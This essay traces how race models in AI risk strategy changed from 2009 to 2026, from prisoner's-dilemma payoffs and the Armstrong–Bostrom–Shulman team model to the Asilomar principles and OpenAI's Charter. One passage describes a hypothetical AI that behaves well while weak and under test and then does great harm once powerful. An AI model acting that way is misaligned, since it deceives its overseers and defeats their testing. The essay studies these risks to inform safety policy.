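# From rival AI teams to rival nations: how race models in AI risk strategy changed, 2009 to 2026

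## What a race model is and what it takes for granted

Many people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence describe its development as a race. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Whoever builds such a system first might gain great wealth or power, but a careless builder might lose control of it, with catastrophic results for everybody. Competitors therefore have a reason to hurry, and they may save time by cutting the testing and research that would have kept the system safe. A race model describes this situation, in equations or only in words, as one in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. Writers have variously treated research teams, companies and governments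 as the competitors.

### Arms races and technology races

In an ordinary arms race, two states stockpile weapons that both already know how to build. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described the textbook version in *Time* in 2023, in which each side spends money on weapons and neither gains on the other, but either would lose the war if it stopped alone. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this a quantitative race, because the stock of arms grows while the technology stays the same. Its main dangers are war and wasted money.

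A technology race is a contest to be first to something that nobody has yet, such as the atomic bomb in the early 1940s. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to two differences from an arms race. The reward may come all at once, as a sudden jump in one state's power, so it makes little sense to picture the rivals bargaining over shares. The work itself can also go wrong, even without a war. Their example is an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory that killed people in Sverdlovsk. Grace adds a difference specific to AI. In a classic arms race one side could, at least in theory, get ahead and win, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself."

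A model of how a race would work doesn't show that one is under way. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race, but warned that even the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

### Safety against speed

Race models assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which effort spent on safety lowers a racer's chance of finishing first. Money, staff and computing time are limited, and more testing delays release. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list the costs of careful development, which include curating data, testing, studying social effects and sometimes abandoning a profitable product. They also list pressures towards safety from customers who avoid dangerous products, courts that award damages and regulators who intervene. They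 judge these pressures to be weaker for AI than for most industries, partly because buyers can hardly tell how safe a complex system is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and by their account he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project's scientists showed that ignition was improbable and went ahead. They hurried partly because nobody in Washington knew how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

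### Two racers, two choices

A small table shows the logic. Two racers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by being fast, so A chooses fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast, so A chooses fast again. B reasons in the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. The result (fast, fast) is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player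 can do better by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

The 4 is the value of winning unsafely, by rushing past a careful rival. That value could instead be 2, because a system built in haste may well turn on its builder. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful, getting 3 instead of 2. If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast, getting 1 instead of 0. There are now two equilibria, (careful, careful) and (fast, fast), and both racers prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma. A racer in a stag hunt rushes only if it distrusts its rival, whereas a racer in a prisoner's dilemma rushes even when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

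In fuller models, changing one payoff usually changes others, because an accident also hurts the racer who was careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models this for two countries. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If one country hurries and the other does not, the careful one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either hurries, both suffer a loss c from accidents, misuse and war. Hurrying against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers it by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger than c, and has the two equilibria of a stag hunt when it is smaller.

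If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from hurrying is 2, and two careful countries expect a payoff of 6 each. When c = 1, a country expects 7 from hurrying alone, so it hurries. When c = 3, it expects only 5, so it holds back if it trusts the other to do the same.

A philosophy teacher reached a similar result in a different way in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. In this model, being careful means not building superintelligence at all, and if neither side builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not. Building alone is therefore worse on average than not building once the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Grace (2026) likewise writes in *AI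 as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly." One reader of the LessWrong post objected that a leader might value victory as highly as he dreads disaster, for instance if he hoped that superintelligence would save him from dying of old age. His threshold would then be 50 percent.

That formula does not include how bad it is to lose, because a side whose rival builds nothing cannot lose the race. Fear of defeat therefore gives it no reason to start. In the RAND model, the careful countries keep developing AGI at a slower pace, so one of them still comes second, and the gap between first and second place matters a great deal. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is "really" a prisoner's dilemma comes down to whether the alternative to racing is modeled as a slower race or no race, and to the odds of disaster.

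### Four assumptions

Every race model must specify who the racers are, what the prize is, how much haste helps, and who suffers from an accident.

The choice of racers determines whose motives the model considers and who could change course. Askell and colleagues treat companies as the racers, and companies answer to customers, courts and their own employees. Abraham and colleagues treat countries as the racers and assume that each country's companies follow its lead, which is a strong simplification. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also treat states as single players in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), but they concede that an American administration wants to win the next election as well as serve the country's long-run interest, and that the two goals can conflict.

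Most models have a finish line and a large reward for crossing it first. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, criticizes the race metaphor for implying a finish line. Askell and colleagues had allowed for this doubt in 2019, noting that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and often do better than the leader, and that AI development might be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. A related quantity, enmity, measures how much a racer loses when a rival succeeds safely. It runs from 0, where the racer loses nothing, to 1, where a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

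Race models differ in how much haste helps. In the RAND model this depends on x. As x approaches one half, hurrying gives no advantage and the incentive to do it disappears. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a related quantity, decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead in performance determines the winner. There is little evidence for any particular value, since nobody has run this race before. Abraham and colleagues themselves mention that a hurried developer might cause small accidents, provoke a public backlash and end up slower.

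How a race model treats accidents changes its answer. In the RAND model, the accident cost c falls on both countries as soon as one of them rushes, and it does not grow when the second joins in. Once one country rushes, the other therefore loses nothing more by rushing too, so (fast, fast) remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Roussel and colleagues tie the danger to the winner instead. A state that races and wins brings disaster with a probability of 15 percent, and a state that pauses and still wins brings none. They measure the cost of disaster against the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, a prize that goes wholly to the winner and an outcome that leaves little to luck, the formulas in their appendix yield three ranges:

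- If disaster costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state does best to pause even while its rival races.

When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. The top range depends on an odd feature of the model. A state that "pauses" against a racing rival keeps about an 18 percent chance of finishing first, so it can still prevent the disaster by winning. If pausing meant truly stopping, the state could not win, and the argument for pausing alone would lose its basis. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, lets the shared risks accumulate over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

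Strategists have argued over all four assumptions since 2009, but race models have changed mostly in who the racers are and what the prize is.

### Why second place looks intolerable

The largest prize in this literature is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what it would take for superintelligence to confer a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability would have to be very fast. If it were gradual, other states could keep up by building their own systems, or see the danger early and interfere. The new system would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to strike back after an attack.

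A state that expects all this has a reason to rush even if it takes the danger of an accident seriously. Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. Suppose they also rate Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will then build, since 10 percent is less than 20. In the table's terms, losing the race and suffering a disaster have the same payoff, so caution protects a state from nothing worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman reply that the 20 percent depends on what China expects the United States to do. If both governments would rather that nobody built a superintelligence, the game is a stag hunt.

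Others doubt that the advantage could be so complete. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others' view that spies would soon erase any lead. They add that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. That seems right, and it applies to the race too, because governments act on what they believe would happen if they came second.

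The assumed racers changed several times. The earliest analyses, in 2009, described states competing for powerful AI. Formal models then replaced states with abstract teams, as in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). From about 2017, attention turned to real laboratories and the promises they might make not to race one another. Over the same years, China's 2017 AI plan began to draw strategists back to governments, and the American chip export controls of 2022 and a group of 2024 essays arguing for a Western lead drew them further. By 2026 the usual racers were the United States and China, and Rendall and colleagues wrote that a narrative of a race already under way had taken hold in the United States.

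## From states to abstract teams: the first race models, 2009 to 2016

The first analysts of an AI race approached it through arms control. Around 2009 a number of writers expected that software at least as capable as skilled people would design its own successors, setting off an "intelligence explosion", a burst of technical progress too fast for people to supervise. Some of them wanted regulators to slow the field to allow time to make the machines safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some pointed to the failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) took up this debate and asked how far the nuclear comparison holds for software.

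A forerunner of the idea appeared in 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence would change war far more than Pentagon planners expected. Those planners were already warning of new "global peer competitors" between 2005 and 2025. But Gubrud wrote mainly about nanotechnology, and the line of argument that leads to today's race models starts with Shulman.

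### States as the racers

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared ordinary military AI with an intelligence explosion in an extended abstract for a book on the latter. Ordinary military AI did not worry them much, because a state that lags slightly in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion would be different because of its speed. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get sole use of advanced AI for some months or years, then use it to speed up research. If research ran twenty times as fast (an invented figure), a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A rival only a few months behind could therefore be several generations of technology behind. They thought a gap of that size was much more likely than any single new weapon to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear rival.

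To judge whether the leader would really be months ahead, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the nuclear record. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so at least three years separated each from the next, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. This is limited evidence about AI, because there are only five cases and a bomb needs factories to make its uranium or plutonium, whereas a thief can copy software in an afternoon. Shulman and Armstrong knew that the answer depended on how fast the technology would spread, and left that question for their full paper.

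They also thought the research itself was more dangerous. The Manhattan Project made only informal calculations about igniting the atmosphere before the tests, and a formal analysis came afterward. Because the danger turned out to be negligible, there is little historical evidence of what leaders would do if a weapon they expected to bring victory carried a large risk of killing everyone.

Advanced AI might force that choice on them. A system with almost any goal would benefit from resources and defences against attack, so it might behave well while weak and under test, then do great harm once powerful. Shulman and Armstrong thought that developers who had time and took care could very probably avoid this by abandoning the riskier designs. In a race, they might not have the time. A race would endanger all of humanity, though only one state would get the benefits of being first.

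The abstract also gives examples of what a hurried state might trade away. More computing power would let AIs work faster than people, or in enormous numbers, but people could no longer follow their work in detail. Programs that make decisions at that pace need very general rules, which are harder to predict. Shulman and Armstrong added that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would be more likely to take the lead. If they were right, the winner of a race is more likely than the other racers to have underestimated the danger.

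Their view of treaties was mixed. They thought states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power is a limited threat, because deterrence works and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies, but one state's intelligence explosion would expose every other state to an accident or to domination. However, an AI agreement would be harder to check. Bombs need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research, as they saw it in 2011, needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member's territory. The other members also couldn't count on punishing a cheat, since a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion could withstand their sanctions. And governments would be unlikely to give up AI's economic and medical benefits without strong evidence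 of a grave and imminent danger.

They did see victory by some powers as a possible way out. If early AI systems gave those powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, they could use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on the later steps. But a national monopoly might also end in permanent totalitarianism.

### Would governments take over?

Shulman and Armstrong largely assumed that states would run the race. Tomasik argued for this in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thought that unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, they would not leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, and that at some point the American military would confiscate the AI project from its owners. He named Google or Goldman Sachs as the owner in the version first posted on LessWrong, and Google or Facebook after revisions that ended in 2016.

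He granted that the American government was often clumsy with computers, but said the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) showed what it could do when it tried. He allowed for exceptions if AI improved too suddenly for any government to notice in time, or if private developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that sheltered them. Some commenters on LessWrong were less sure that governments were capable enough. One remarked that governments had trouble building ordinary websites, and another guessed that most top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 from the government.

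China was already the example of a rival. Tomasik called a race between it and the United States "one reasonable possibility". He also quoted a footnote from a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers about a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They agreed that the American government would not block AI out of fear of an intelligence explosion, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. On that reasoning, the American government would see Chinese AI as far more dangerous than American AI.

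The economist James Miller posted fictional passages from his book *Singularity Rising* in the comments, in which an American president addresses his generals. In one scene the president wants the two countries to monitor each other's programmes, but realises that each would build a fake one for the other to watch. China's real programme has only twenty software engineers, so he doubts his spies can get inside it, and he orders his own team to proceed quickly. In another scene his advisers put the chance that a Chinese AI would wipe out mankind at 20 percent. He orders a strike on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs, reasoning that without a rival his team could take ten years to make its own AI safe. The scenes only work if an AI programme is small enough to hide.

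Even so, Tomasik thought that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West race among a dozen private AI developers". Each of a dozen companies would have to trust eleven others, while two governments can sign a treaty and, because they deal with each other repeatedly, punish each other for cheating.

Most of his remedies came from arms control: stronger international institutions, better treaties and compliance checks, and research on why arms races start. He also hoped nationalism would weaken, because if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, he wrote, the race would be pointless. He was not very hopeful about any of these remedies. He cited Ted Greenwood, who had found in 1986 that no arms agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to develop, and John McGinnis, who in 2010 expected limits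 on AI weapons to meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. One commenter reported that Shulman's paper had suggested checking compliance with lie detection, but doubted that governments would tolerate it.

Tomasik also worried that writing about an AI race might help to start one, because a friend had warned him that governments would take the idea seriously and begin racing earlier. He published anyway because he reasoned that popular films had already spread the idea of super-powerful AI, and that governments that thought about it decades ahead would be more likely to negotiate than to panic.

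### Teams and scores

In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong announced a mathematical model in which the danger of an accident depended on the number of competitors, the role of luck in development times, how much speed could be gained by taking more risk, and how strongly each competitor wanted to be first with a safe AI. *Racing to the Precipice*, a report they wrote with Nick Bostrom for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented a model with much the same factors in October 2013. Shulman contributed as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The journal *AI & Society* published the report online in 2015 and in print in 2016.

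The competitors in the new model were "teams", which could be companies, university groups or governments. The model no longer included armies, spies or treaties. A commenter on the 2011 abstract had asked whether a corporate arms race, involving IBM for example, also deserved consideration, and this model could cover both IBM and the Pentagon.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If a team with capability 0.9 chooses safety 0.8, its score is 0.1. A weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3 scores 0.3 and beats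 it, and the chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams.

The ceiling µ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, while the best and worst possible teams differ in capability by µ. Almost any team can win by being reckless if µ is 0.1, but recklessness hardly helps if µ is 10.

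Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

### Nobody knows anyone's capability

In the first case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

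All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. With two teams this is the chance that the rival was ahead by less than ε, and the figure stays the same with more teams.
- Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win at the same level of safety is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut gains it ε × se/µ.
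- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and it now wins with an extra risk of disaster ε. That costs it ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, and therefore

s = µ / (en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. If µ is 2 instead, both choose complete safety.

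### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can choose its safety level accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always gets a higher score, so a team wins if all n − 1 of its rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting safety by ε lowers the team's expected payoff by ε times that probability, for the same reason as before.

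The gain is a little harder to find. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. A cut of ε therefore overtakes rivals whose capability is higher by up to ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. When the gain equals the cost, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). A straight line through zero solves this:

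s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability.

When µ = 1, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of ⅔, so the winner's safety averages ⅓ and the chance of disaster is 0.67. When µ = 2, the average capability is 4/3 and the chance of disaster is 0.33. In general, if µ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]. The integral in the report confirms that the numerator is n times µ, not µ to the power n.

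### Everybody knows everyone's capability

When all capabilities are public, only the two best teams matter. If the best team leads by Δ, the second can win only by choosing a safety at least Δ lower than the leader's. When the leader chooses s, winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to try to win as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

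So the leader always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the two are level, the leader takes no precautions. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the average gap is ⅓, so the winner's safety again averages ⅓ and the chance of disaster is 0.67. With µ = 2 the average gap doubles, which would lower the chance of disaster to 0.33 if the whole gap counted towards safety. But safety cannot go above 1, so the chance is 0.42.

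### What raises the risk and what lowers it

The table shows the chance of disaster for several combinations, worked out from the formulas in the report.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
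| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The more skill matters compared with haste, the lower the risk, whatever the teams know. When skill matters very little (µ is close to 0), the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues didn't think anybody could do much to change µ, since the technology largely determines it. At best, funders could favour lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

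Lower enmity also reduces the risk in all three cases, and they saw more ways to influence it. Teams and nations could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. With enough trust, they might even agree to be safer than they would be at the Nash equilibrium.

In their formula for teams that know only their own capability, though, risk doesn't disappear as enmity (e) approaches 0. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk is 0.67 at e = 1 and 0.56 at e = 0.5, and it falls only to about 0.33 as e approaches 0. When enmity is low, each team spends nearly all its capability on safety, so the scores bunch together and a tiny cut in safety can move a team ahead of many possible rivals. Even a faint preference for winning is then enough to reduce safety. This looks like a side effect of the rule that the top score always wins, however small the margin, and it doesn't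 show that trust between real laboratories can't do much.

Adding teams increases the danger when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and when every team knows all of them. When each team knows only its own, the effect can reverse. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because only teams of low capability take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely a weak one. The reversal starts at a µ of roughly 3.8, so capability has to matter much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams. They thought splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

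They were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak gives up little by cutting safety, because it would rarely win by being careful. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, such knowledge raises the risk of disaster from zero to at least one in three. By their account, AI researchers in 2013 were still mostly ignorant, so the model implies that the danger would grow as the field matured and teams learned where they stood.

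Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, public knowledge is safer (a risk of 0.42 against 0.56), because a team that can see it has a comfortable lead has room to be careful. At higher µ, private knowledge is safer. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1 percent if each knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if both know everything. A disaster under private knowledge requires all the teams to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, while under public knowledge it only requires the top two to be close.

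Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They conceded that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues later revised the information result in a model of racing states.

### What the model leaves out

Each team moves only once in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They describe teams gradually cutting safety in response to one another, but compute only the point where the cutting stops. A team in the model can't slow down after learning that its system is more dangerous than it thought, and it can't punish a rival that cheated or reward one that kept its word. That is a large omission for a theory about cooperation, since Tomasik's case for preferring a race between two governments depended on their dealing with each other repeatedly.

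In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real projects are also subject to luck, delays and breakthroughs, and a team that expects luck to decide much of the outcome has less reason to give up safety for a small gain in score. When teams have no information about capabilities, that uncertainty has an effect similar to luck, which may be one reason this case is the safest.

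Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and the same view of the danger. Their model therefore can't represent a race in which the United States would hate to lose to China but not to Britain, or one in which some racers think the danger is imaginary. It also can't capture Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 remark that the most optimistic or cavalier powers would tend to lead. The model excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, though some of Miller's fictional presidents come close to that preference.

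The model also includes no reward for safety before the race ends. It omits the pressures from customers, courts and regulators that Askell and colleagues list.

Nobody has measured µ or e either, so the percentages above are mainly useful for showing whether risk rises or falls when something changes. Armstrong and colleagues knew most of this, and in a footnote they listed refinements such as uncertain capabilities, unequal enmities and a race that unfolds over time. In their 2016 abstract, they made the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". The model was simple enough for others to extend. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, for example, adds a pledge by firms to share extremely large profits, which makes losing the race less bad.

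### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the race to a much larger audience, devoting part of its fourteenth chapter to "the race dynamic". He argued that a race would lead projects to invest less in safety, and would make states less likely to collaborate and more likely to mistrust one another. Collaboration, he wrote, would leave more room for safety work, help to prevent violent conflict and let projects share ideas on the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence doing what its makers intend.

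Tomasik objected to the point about sharing ideas, because rivals who keep quiet about how to control AI also keep quiet about how to make it more capable. Secrecy therefore slows the race as well as making it less safe, and he couldn't tell which effect was larger. The 2013 model can't show which is larger, because it fixes capabilities from the start and doesn't let teams learn from each other.

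According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary on LessWrong, Bostrom also thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most from it. This resembles the team model's result that ignorance is safer. But at such an early stage, few people think the project is important enough to bother with. He also warned that collaboration before the arrival of superintelligence need not lead to collaboration afterwards. A race without any cooperation could also end in a kind of unity, with one winner in charge of everything.

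A joint international project might need almost unattainable security and near-complete isolation from the world. Governments would find it hard to trust a project they could barely inspect, even though its whole purpose would be to have their trust.

For the time being, Bostrom proposed a much more modest step, which he called the common good principle. It says that developers should build superintelligence only for everybody's good, guided by moral ideals that most people hold. In the model's terms, this is an attempt to lower e, because a team that expects a share in a rival's success loses less by coming second. Developers can easily announce such a principle, but its effect on e depends on whether rivals believe them.

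Miles Brundage, who later worked with Askell on cooperation between AI companies, agreed with much of the chapter but pointed out that many of its proposals depend on AI having low "recalcitrance," Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve. If AI turns out to be hard to improve, no project will suddenly gain a lead that the others can't close.

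## Promises among laboratories not to race, 2017 to 2026

In January 2017 many researchers publicly endorsed something close to Bostrom's common good principle. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, brought academics and company researchers to a conference at Asilomar in California. GeekWire noted that a 1975 meeting there had tried to define the limits of biotechnology. The 2017 conference produced 23 principles for AI.

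### The Asilomar principles

Principle 5 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The racers are teams, as in the 2013 model, and they remain free to compete on everything except safety. Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, where the racers are armies. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, said that this race had already begun, with "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians.

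Principle 23, the one that resembles Bostrom's, calls for superintelligence to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This wording implies that a state could keep the benefits for itself, but none of the 23 principles covers a race between states to build general AI.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed opinions from existing reports into a draft list of principles. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the draft. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, sometimes producing rival versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, a high threshold that favours wording few people object to.

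Signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles included Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, and Guruduth Banavar of IBM. The Future of Life Institute's web page gives two different counts, one of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, and one of 5,720 signatures. California endorsed the principles in August 2018. In the Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Jessica Cussins, who led its AI policy work, said that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics".

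Signing did not oblige anyone to do anything. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene acknowledged this in the Future of Life Institute's *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, but thought it worth building a culture of cooperation "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk suggested that researchers might give such a culture some force. Companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers, so those researchers could make demands about which projects they worked on and how openly they worked. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, agreed with the sentiment and asked for "a next step to make that happen".

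Others doubted that companies could stay out of a race. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quoted Elon Musk as saying that if you do, your competitors "will crush you". Susan Craw, a computing professor, expected principle 5 to be hard to enforce except "by people accepting the principle". Conn also noted that the Partnership on AI, an industry body for sharing good practice, consisted mainly of Western organisations, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up.

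In October 2017 the AI company GoodAI held its second workshop on avoiding an AI race, in Tokyo, with participants from Cambridge, Tokyo and Peking universities among others. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported that the group would rather guide the race than avoid it, since competition can also be useful. The group's working assumption was that companies were then racing only to build better specialised AI, and that a winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years. One of its aims was to make it "okay to come second", which in the 2013 model means lowering enmity. GoodAI also planned a public competition for essays and solutions, to launch on 18 January 2018.

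### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI made a far more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

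In the 2013 model, this stop-and-assist clause lowers enmity and removes a team from the race. Enmity falls because OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, which puts e at or near 0 for a rival it approves of. Now suppose three teams know one another's capabilities, with µ = 1 and e = 1. On average, the best team leads the second by a quarter and the third by a half. Its safety equals its lead over the nearest challenger, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the second team stands aside, the third becomes the nearest challenger, and the chance falls to 50 percent.

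The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a leading project can make the leader safer only if the leader believes the promise when it decides how careful to be. Otherwise the leader keeps cutting corners on safety until OpenAI stops competing. The clause would also take effect late. Until then, the Charter required OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which would make it one more strong competitor. If OpenAI itself was in front, the clause did nothing to slow it or its pursuers.

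### What the clause left open

The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or name anyone to judge whether a project qualifies. In practice, OpenAI's leaders would have to make that judgment about a rival when they had the most to lose by saying yes.

OpenAI would also need to know how close the rival was. Laboratories can keep their best results private, and a rival might exaggerate its progress to make OpenAI give up. OpenAI was still looking for a common measure in late 2026, when it published its own models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to TechCrunch's reporting, as summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders could not verify the scores because they came from OpenAI's internal code. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, conceded that such scores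 can hardly be compared between laboratories and miss some kinds of improvement.

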